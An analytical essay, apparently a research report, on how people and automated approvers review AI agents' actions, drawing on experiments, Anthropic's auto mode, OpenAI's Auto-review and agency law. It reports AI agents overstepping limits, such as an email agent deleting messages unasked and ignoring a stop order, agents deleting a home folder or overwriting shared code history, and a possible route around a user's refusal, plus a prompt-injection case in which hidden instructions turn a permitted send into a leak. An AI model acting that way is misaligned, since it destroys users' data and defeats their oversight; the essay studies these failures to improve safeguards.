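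*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where the AI agent should seek approval even though it knows what to do, for example because the price of an item has risen sharply. Other tasks require it to resolve an ambiguity or report that a request is impossible. The best AI agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the 516 tasks. One based on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, but on 78.1% when it had the user's information from the start, so much of the difficulty lay in getting that information from the user.

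Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones. It became better at asking and completed more tasks, and training on database work also helped with programming. The AI agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. In about 84% of all cases, clear and vague, it correctly judged whether a question was needed.

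AI agents' difficulty with asking good questions is therefore probably at least partly temporary. But an AI agent that asks more often uses more of the user's attention. According to *LHAW* (2026), current AI agents lack a robust way to ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption. If approval fatigue works roughly as Turan assumes, training an AI agent to ask about everything could make its user less safe.

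### An instruction to ask that did not hold

An AI agent explicitly told to ask should not need to notice its own doubt. But in February 2026 such an instruction failed for Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety as director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, for managing her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She then used it on her real inbox, with the instruction "confirm before acting".

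The agent began deleting messages without asking. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her calling this a "rookie mistake", because her real inbox was much larger than the one she had used for testing. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the volume of data triggered compaction, in which software shortens the record of a long session so the model can continue. If she is right, compaction may have removed the instruction to ask along with older material.

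Yue had reserved the decision for herself in plain words, as a careful principal would under an express-grant rule, and a question would have reached her phone in seconds. But her instruction was only part of the text the model was working from, and nothing else prevented the deletions. Yan cites the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

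A separate program could enforce an express-authorization rule by intercepting every deletion the AI agent sends to the email service and holding it until the user approves. Yan built a program of this general type, and Ji and colleagues recommend similar controls for high-risk actions. Such a program would still work if the model lost track of its instructions. But with a very full inbox, it might prompt Yue about hundreds of messages, and its protection would depend on how carefully she read the prompts.

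## Experiments with asking each time and with rules set in advance

Researchers began measuring how carefully people read permission requests long before AI agents made them. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installing it. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that 17% of users paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of the 308 people in their online survey could answer three questions about what permissions meant. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked 102 students to install and rate three apps every weekday for three weeks. They told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos, after quizzing them on those four. The students saw about five warnings a day. When the warnings always looked the same, the students rejected 87% of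 the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The rate fell only to 76% when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

### One dangerous command in a session

A developer who uses a coding agent may see more prompts in a day than those students saw in three weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, describes an experiment on how well people review these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

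Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated approver, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated approver's rate stayed flat. In an earlier study of a similar problem, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues got people used to an ordinary pop-up dialog and then changed its text. According to Vance and colleagues, showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed the change at once to about a third. The fall in Anthropic's experiment is about as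 steep.

Approval fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. If all testers had been as alert, they would have caught it about 17% of the time instead of 13.6%. The reviewer in Turan's model, by contrast, makes no mistakes until tired.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not report whether it chose those points at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

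The testers also caught very little that the automated approver missed, refusing six of the 116 commands it allowed. If a command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the automated approver's own.

With so many testers, chance alone would normally move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own code was at risk might read more carefully. Some testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do any harm. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch than most real mistakes.

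The automated approver's result has a different limitation, since a program that blocked every command would have a catch rate of 100% but be useless. A fair comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that the testers and the automated approver each refused, which Anthropic does not give for this experiment. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to support making automated approval the default.

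Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and a model graded the harm in each. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. Unlike the experiment, these data cover people's own work. But nobody assigned users to an approval method at random, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or habits. The figures also describe only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often such harm occurs in general.

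### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. If users never refuse a command they want, the share of prompts they refuse equals the share of commands that are unwanted multiplied by the fraction of those that users catch. A 3% refusal rate could mean that 3% of commands are unwanted and users catch them all, or that 30% are unwanted and users catch a tenth of them.

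Anthropic knew which command in the experiment was dangerous, so it could measure how often testers caught it. But if users at work had the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, about 22% of all commands would have to be unwanted to produce a refusal rate of 3%, which seems far too high. More likely, users at work catch a larger share than the testers did, or many of their refusals are of harmless commands that they didn't have in mind. The catch rate and the approval rate measure different things, and the low catch rate is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamp approval than the high approval rate.

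The contrast with plans suggests that users can be critical when asked questions they can answer. A plan describes in ordinary language what the AI agent intends to do, and the user knows better than anyone whether that matches the goal. A command is a technical step that a user like Omar may be unable to judge. Lawyers and clients divide their decisions in a similar way.

There are other explanations for the gap:

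- Plans may simply be wrong more often. A user's first instruction is often vague, and a plan is the first chance to correct a misunderstanding. Once the user has approved a good plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be fine.
- Rejecting a plan may be a normal part of the conversation. A user who likes nine steps out of ten may reject the plan in order to change the tenth.
- A session has few plans and many commands, so users can spend more time on each plan. Refusing a command also interrupts work already under way.
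- Users who want to see a plan may be more careful people to begin with, or may be doing more important work.

Nobody planted harmful steps in the plans, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how often users notice such steps. Users may often reject plans for reasons of taste and miss the dangerous parts.

Approving a plan also does not limit what an AI agent does next unless something enforces the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That would be risky if the agent changed course after meeting an obstacle, because having carefully approved the plan could lead users to pay less attention to the commands that departed from it.

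### A simulated day with an assistant

If people review individual actions badly, it might be better to let them decide in advance, when they are not busy with something else. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They earned $10 each and took about eleven minutes on average.

Every participant supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking an airport ride for $35. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants saw the same plain-English description of each action, but Yan divided them among three designs:

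- **Approval of each action (34 people).** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** A model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. It could not refuse anything, and it referred all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of act: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

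Participants asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automated review and about 40% under standing rules. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (95% CI 3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approval of each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

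Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. The 35 participants set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, users received prompts for 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically, so users personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

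Participants with standing rules were also more willing than the others to approve an overreach action when a prompt appeared:

| Overreach action | Approved, approval of each action | Approved, automated review | Approved, after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
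| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Selection could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Participants who disliked an assistant reading their messages could choose "never", so the people who saw a prompt about it were the more relaxed ones. But counting every overreach action, whether or not it led to a prompt, about 60% still went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% under approval of each action.

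People who chose "ask" may have felt that they had already taken a precaution, or may have seen the prompt as a sign that the system was working as they wanted. The experiment cannot confirm either explanation. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who blocked the least.

Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which could have biased the comparison. The result was similar among the 94 people recruited before that. Standing rules blocked 25 points less than approval of each action, though only 16 of the 94 had standing rules.

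### Whether the blocked actions were unwanted

A more basic objection is that users may welcome overreach. The assigned task did not include calling the airport, but at least 84% of the participants in every group allowed it. Someone who reads a clear description of $12 travel insurance and approves it has arguably chosen to buy it. In agency law, this would count as approval at the time. On this view, the users with standing rules accepted more offers of help but were no less protected.

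Yan recognized this problem and measured personal preferences separately by asking participants beforehand what they would want an assistant to do in eight situations. Results under standing rules were no closer to those answers than results under automated review. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them.

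They may have had good reasons. "Never look through my financial accounts" answers a general question, and a particular request to look at recent transactions may seem less worrying. They may also have given in because the request was in front of them and "allow" was the easy answer. Yan's data are consistent with the idea that people decide better when no transaction is waiting, but cannot show which answer the participants would have stood by a week later.

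The stakes were also imaginary, since participants did not own the bank account or the timesheet and nobody was going to read their messages. That could have made them careless, as in Anthropic's experiment, or more willing to play along with the assistant.

### How far this tests advance grants

Participants who chose "ask" authorized nothing in advance and left the decision for later, so four-fifths of the rules turned into approval at the time. The experiment therefore does not show that deciding in advance fails.

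The few decisive rules, "allow" and "never", blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67%), compared with 33% of the overreach actions that came back as prompts. People chose their own rules, so decisive rules might not have worked as well for everybody.

The value of a "never" rule depended heavily on how well its category separated overreach from necessary actions. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so the ten participants who chose "never" for that category blocked 20 overreach actions and lost nothing they needed. In the other three categories, which mixed necessary actions with overreach, "never" rules blocked 11 of each. For example, a participant who forbade all spending avoided the lounge pass but also lost the ride to the airport.

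Advance grants of authority in law are often more precise. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, for example, sets a default limit on the size of gifts. Similarly, a user could let an assistant spend up to $40 on transport and nothing on extras. Yan suggests that rules based on the amount, recipient or purpose might make people more willing to decide in advance, but the experiment did not offer such rules.

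An express-grant rule also defaults to refusal, whereas Yan's participants had to choose one of three options for every category, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious one. In an experiment closer to the law, the agent would refuse all spending unless the user had expressly authorized it. That would almost certainly block more overreach, though it would block more necessary actions too. Yan's participants also had little time to think, because they set their four rules in the middle of an eleven-minute session.

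### Prompts that users cannot judge

Yan's prompts were easy to understand, unlike many real ones. A user who cannot tell what an action will do can only guess whether to allow it.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, someone had suffered confirmed harm, such as lost documents. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative; some reports had both problems. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 of the 290, and weaknesses in the software around it to 218.

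The uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effect. One of the study's examples is "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. The prompt does not show those instructions, so a programmer who reads it carefully learns almost nothing about what will happen. Under the *Follansbee* test for brokerage customers, even an expert would not really be in control, because expertise does not help without the contents of the file.

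These reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people write about an AI agent that wiped their drive but seldom about a prompt that led them to refuse a bad command. The reports do show that in some cases better attention would not have been enough.

A permission request can also be dangerous because of earlier steps it doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that approving it would allow what they had forbidden.

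Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of such prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The versions ranged from a short description to a statement of the action's overall consequence, for example that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows".

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
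|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganizing the same facts seems to have helped further, but the estimate is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

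Better prompts therefore require more attention. At fifty prompts a day, the short descriptions would take about 14 minutes to judge and the consequence statements about 28. In the previous section's example, where a mistake causes a loss of 1,000, replacing the short descriptions with consequence statements would raise the value of asking from about 28 to 53. That figure accounts for the harmless requests that people refused, but not for the extra time. For a harmless routine command, the extra 15 seconds or so would mostly be wasted.

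Another approach is to let users judge effects after they happen but before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an AI agent's changes in a separate area and lists the files the agent changed or deleted. The user then accepts or discards the changes. This resembles ratification by a principal who knows the material facts, which is better than approving a command whose effects are still unknown. A user could still accept a long list without reading it. No file system can undo the leak of a password, so theirs still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

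### What developers say they look at

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers suggest that people may overstate how careful they are.

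About three-quarters of the practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This suggests that a catch rate measured across all prompts may understate how carefully people handle requests that look serious. But this extra care doesn't help with serious requests that look routine, such as "python3 setup.py".

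Their answers also point to two facts that prompts often leave out. One is whether the action can be undone. An interviewee who was wary of deletion relied on backups and version control (software that keeps earlier copies of code) to recover from mistakes. Deleting a backed-up file does little harm, but the prompt may look the same when there is no backup. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user could reverse the action.

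The other is how the action relates to the task. Two-thirds of respondents were less likely to allow an action that did not fit what they had asked for. One interviewee gave an AI agent access to an entire workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent stayed within its access but went beyond the user's purpose in granting it. A prompt that names only the folder would not show whether a change fits that purpose.

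Refusals can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. The prompt offered no way to specify whether "no" meant "not with this command" or "not at all".

Repeated approvals are just as hard to interpret. Under the Restatement's test, an AI agent that has received twenty approvals for similar commands might reasonably seem to have authority for the next one. Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Someone interrupted that often may click just to continue, so the approvals are weak evidence of what that person wanted.

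### Why the results differ

The experiments produced very different catch rates:

| Experiment | Unwanted or dangerous requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warnings | About 37% of warnings | 87%, falling to 55% |
| Anthropic, manual approval | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
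| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The danger of the requests does not explain the pattern. People almost always approved Anthropic's commands, which were clearly dangerous, but refused more than half of Yan's overreach actions, which were mostly mild and sometimes helpful.

The frequency of bad requests is a more plausible explanation. In the experiments with high catch rates, at least a third of the requests were bad, so participants were constantly reminded that refusing was sometimes right. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among possibly dozens of good ones. Real use is probably closer to that, which is a reason to take the 13.6% seriously despite the artificial setting.

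Participants also had different tasks. Yan's and Hossain's only had to judge requests. Vance's students had to choose apps, but they knew exactly which permissions to reject and could lose course credit for accepting them. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding work and did not know the prompts mattered to the study.

These differences occur together, so nobody can say how much each one contributes. The evidence is strongest for the wording of the prompt, because Hossain and colleagues varied what people saw while keeping the kind of task and the share of unsafe requests the same. But with only 20 people per version, even those figures are rough.

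Anthropic and Yan also seem to disagree about whether fewer prompts would help. Anthropic's testers caught less after many prompts, which suggests fewer would help. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the number of prompts, but people approved more overreach. However, eighteen prompts in eleven minutes may have been too few to tire Yan's participants. Standing rules might do better over a month of real use, when the alternative is hundreds of prompts.

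The two studies' findings on automated review are compatible because the similarly named approvers had different powers. Anthropic's could block a command by itself, while Yan's could only refer an action to the user. Yan's correctly referred all seven overreach actions, and the users then approved 46% of them.

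## Users who hand over the approval step

The participants in those experiments had to answer whatever prompts they saw, but users of real AI agents can write a standing rule that allows a broad class of commands, switch prompts off, or let a model answer for them.

### Broad rules and missing prompts

According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without an approval prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had either bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

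These figures reflect different degrees of lost control. The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command. Bypassing every prompt can be reasonable in an isolated environment, where a mistake can't affect anything valuable. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against it elsewhere, but the company has not reported how many bypassed sessions were isolated.

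A broad rule is easier to overlook than a bypass. Suppose a user gets tired of approving small Python scripts and allows every command that begins with "python". The rule seems to cover one tool, but it permits nearly everything the user could do at that computer, because the command can run any Python program, including one that deletes folders, sends email or uploads documents.

In legal terms, the user meant to write a narrow express grant and wrote a general one. In Louisiana, a principal can authorize the sale of any of her land in a single sentence, but she has to mention selling. The word "python" doesn't specify any kind of act, so it would authorize neither deletions nor payments under a rule that requires an express grant for them.

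Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules allowing Python or a similar language, which it considers equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule had effectively allowed every command, and in the second, about half had.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". They say that people who want to leave a long task running cannot return every few minutes to approve a routine web request, so these users write broad rules, turn off the restrictions, or approve commands they don't understand. If they are right, a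 rule that requires approval for every act can leave users with less control than one that requires it for only a few.

Some users have lost files after turning off the restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access with no other protection, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, reproduced in Willison (2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder, which normally holds personal files.

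A user who bypasses approval prompts has in effect given the agent a discretionary account. FINRA requires written authorization and frequent reviews when a broker has such an account, but the agent's user only has to change one setting, and nobody has to review what the agent does afterwards.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail how the company's automated approver works. The central part is a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into those to allow and those to block. The process has six steps:

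1. A separate program scans what the AI agent reads, such as web pages and files, for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning.
2. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as the Python one, until the user leaves the mode.
3. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control lets the user review them later.
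4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
5. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
6. After a block, the AI agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the decisions to the user. If the software is running with no user to ask, it stops.

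That last step follows the rule in the *Yarkand* case, where the owners' silence did not enlarge the master's authority.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the AI agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not argue its way to an approval, as a disloyal human agent might. The classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier commands either, so it can't check, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" found that ID in a search or made it up.

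More than twenty default rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, evade review, or interfere with other people's work. Most of these rules don't apply if the user has clearly asked for the action. By August 2026 Anthropic had added "hard denies", which apply even then. The main one blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

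The auto mode classifier's instructions on consent come close to an express-grant rule. Anthropic writes that whatever the AI agent chooses on its own "is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. In one case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the agent guessed the target.

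Applying the rule is harder than stating it. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' AI agents, on 52 real cases of overreach, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach allowed | Artificial leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more overreach through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

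In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the AI agent overwrote the code's shared history. In other cases the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for similar acts. The classifier was inferring permission from a general grant, which the Louisiana court refused to do for Buford Aucoin. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried made the results worse overall.

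### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that it might allow some risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

Five months later, on August 14, Claude Code began starting new sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans unless the user had set a different default. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to choose it. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic's published safety data cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about apps that people use for other kinds of work.

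The change of default also affects what a user's consent means. A user who turned on auto mode in March chose to let a model approve actions, while one who never opened the settings got it by default in August, after a week's public notice and a message in the product. American brokerage firms must wait at least 30 days before they treat a customer's silence as consent to a change of fund. The shorter notice is easier to defend because users can switch back to manual approval with a keystroke, provided they know the setting exists.

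### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Both percentages describe only flagged sessions, so comparing the two modes overall also requires knowing how often each was flagged, which Anthropic does not report. If there were 100,000 sessions of each type and Anthropic's safety system flagged 1,000 of each, serious harm would occur in 63 flagged sessions under manual approval and 24 under auto mode. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 3,000 auto mode sessions, the numbers would be 63 and 72, and auto mode would look worse. The ranking reverses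 once the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

Users' choice of mode may also have skewed the comparison. Some people go back to manual approval for dangerous tasks, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to go wrong and would have the opposite effect.

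Some users who had not asked for an action may still have clicked "allow" when prompted, which agency law could treat as approval at the time. Others may have seen no prompt because a broad rule had let the command through. The 6.3% therefore measures manual approval as people actually use it, including these shortcuts. It is the right comparison for someone who takes the same shortcuts, but we can infer little from it about someone who reads every command.

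### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own automated approver in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the internet, and it must ask before going beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it keeps the same limits and changes only who answers Codex's requests.

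The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. It reads a shortened record of the session and the exact request, and it can look up missing facts but can't change anything. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it also sees some of the main agent's messages and the results of that agent's commands. This gives it more context but also more text that could mislead it. It does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning.

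The reviewer looks mainly for leaks of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security, and destruction that may be irreversible. After a refusal, Codex must find a safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the current turn. Requests to control an app through its screen still go directly to the user.

A user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and only for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and may still refuse it if its policy does not let users overrule that kind of block. This is much narrower than "don't ask again", because the user approves one identified action at the time, which does not imply permission for the next.

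Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example of how few actions reach the user. Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have seen all 720 requests.

In their tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved. This shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests users would approve, but it is poor evidence of good judgment, since users approve almost everything. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Those results date from April, and OpenAI released a new version around the start of August. By November, OpenAI was describing Auto-review as one of several protections for its own continuously running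 AI agents, alongside sandboxes and activity monitoring.

### May a delegate delegate?

Under an old maxim of agency law, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate. A principal chooses an agent for that person's honesty and skill, and the choice means little if the agent can hand the job to a stranger. Stimmel Law, a law firm, says delegation requires the principal's express permission. UpCounsel's *Subagents* also allows it when the custom of a trade implies permission, or when there is an urgent need to appoint somebody.

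The American Law Institute's Restatement is closer to the generous version. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's work for the principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment, and actual authority can be inferred. The agent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act does not allow that inference. It lists delegating authority among the acts that need an express grant, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gave the same reason for it as for the rest of the list. But a general grant lets an agent hire a lawyer, an accountant or even an investment manager with discretion. Helen's son Paul could therefore pay an accountant to prepare her tax return, but he could not make the accountant her agent in his place unless she had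 initialed the line for delegation.

A user may still appoint an automated approver, because the user is the principal and the maxim binds only delegates. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from people the principal has designated. If a shopkeeper tells her buyer to clear every large order with her bookkeeper, the buyer must obey the bookkeeper. Software is not a person in this sense, but a user who appoints an automated approver sets up the same kind of arrangement.

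The situation is different when an AI agent passes on authority it received from the user. Coding agents often divide a task and start other AI agents to do the parts. This is normal practice, so a user who assigns a large programming job to such a product has probably accepted it. But the user has not agreed to let the helpers do more than the first agent was allowed to do. Anthropic explains how this might happen. The first agent's orders reach the helper where a user's instructions would normally appear, so a task the agent invented looks like one the user requested.

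Auto mode checks the handoff before the helper starts, when the classifier can still compare the task with the user's own words and refuse it. After the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything the helper did but can only attach a warning to the results. Auto mode also forbids an AI agent to change its own permission settings. This preserves the law's distinction, under which the user may choose who approves the agent's actions but the agent may not.

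The Restatement's other safeguard, making an agent responsible for the subagents it appoints, does not carry over to AI agents. This responsibility gives a human agent a reason to choose subagents carefully. An AI agent has no money to pay for a subagent's mistake, so the loss will usually fall on the user unless the company accepts it.

A user can validly appoint an approver, but the appointment has limits. Turning on auto mode would not meet the Restatement's conditions for consent to disloyal conduct, because the user specifies no type of act and the facts about each later action go to the classifier instead of the user. Under section 3.04, an agent's performance of a nondelegable act does not count as the principal's, and an approver's permission could not change that.

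### A reviewer that does not tire

The best argument for automated approval is that a classifier checks commands equally well all day, unlike the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. It can also judge commands that a user like Omar doesn't understand, and it leaves users more attention for plans and other questions they are better placed to answer.

The value of auto mode depends on what it replaces. Anthropic acknowledges that it is a large improvement for people who were bypassing prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. The first group is large, since a quarter of sessions began with no prompts at all. The second may be small, but the experiments cannot measure its size.

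High stakes weaken the argument. In the earlier example where a mistake cost 10,000, the classifier's 89% catch rate from that experiment was too low to beat a flat refusal. The classifier caught only about 83% of the real overreach.

A more awkward problem is that one company may supply both the AI agent and its approver, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the two roles because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, and so to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. Separating the roles helps with that, but the company still has an interest in a product that rarely interrupts. Anthropic advertises that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The conflict is milder than in the churning cases, because the company doesn't earn a commission on each approval as a broker does on each trade, and a widely reported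 disaster would hurt it. But the company sets the threshold for blocking, and the user usually can't tell whether that threshold is right.

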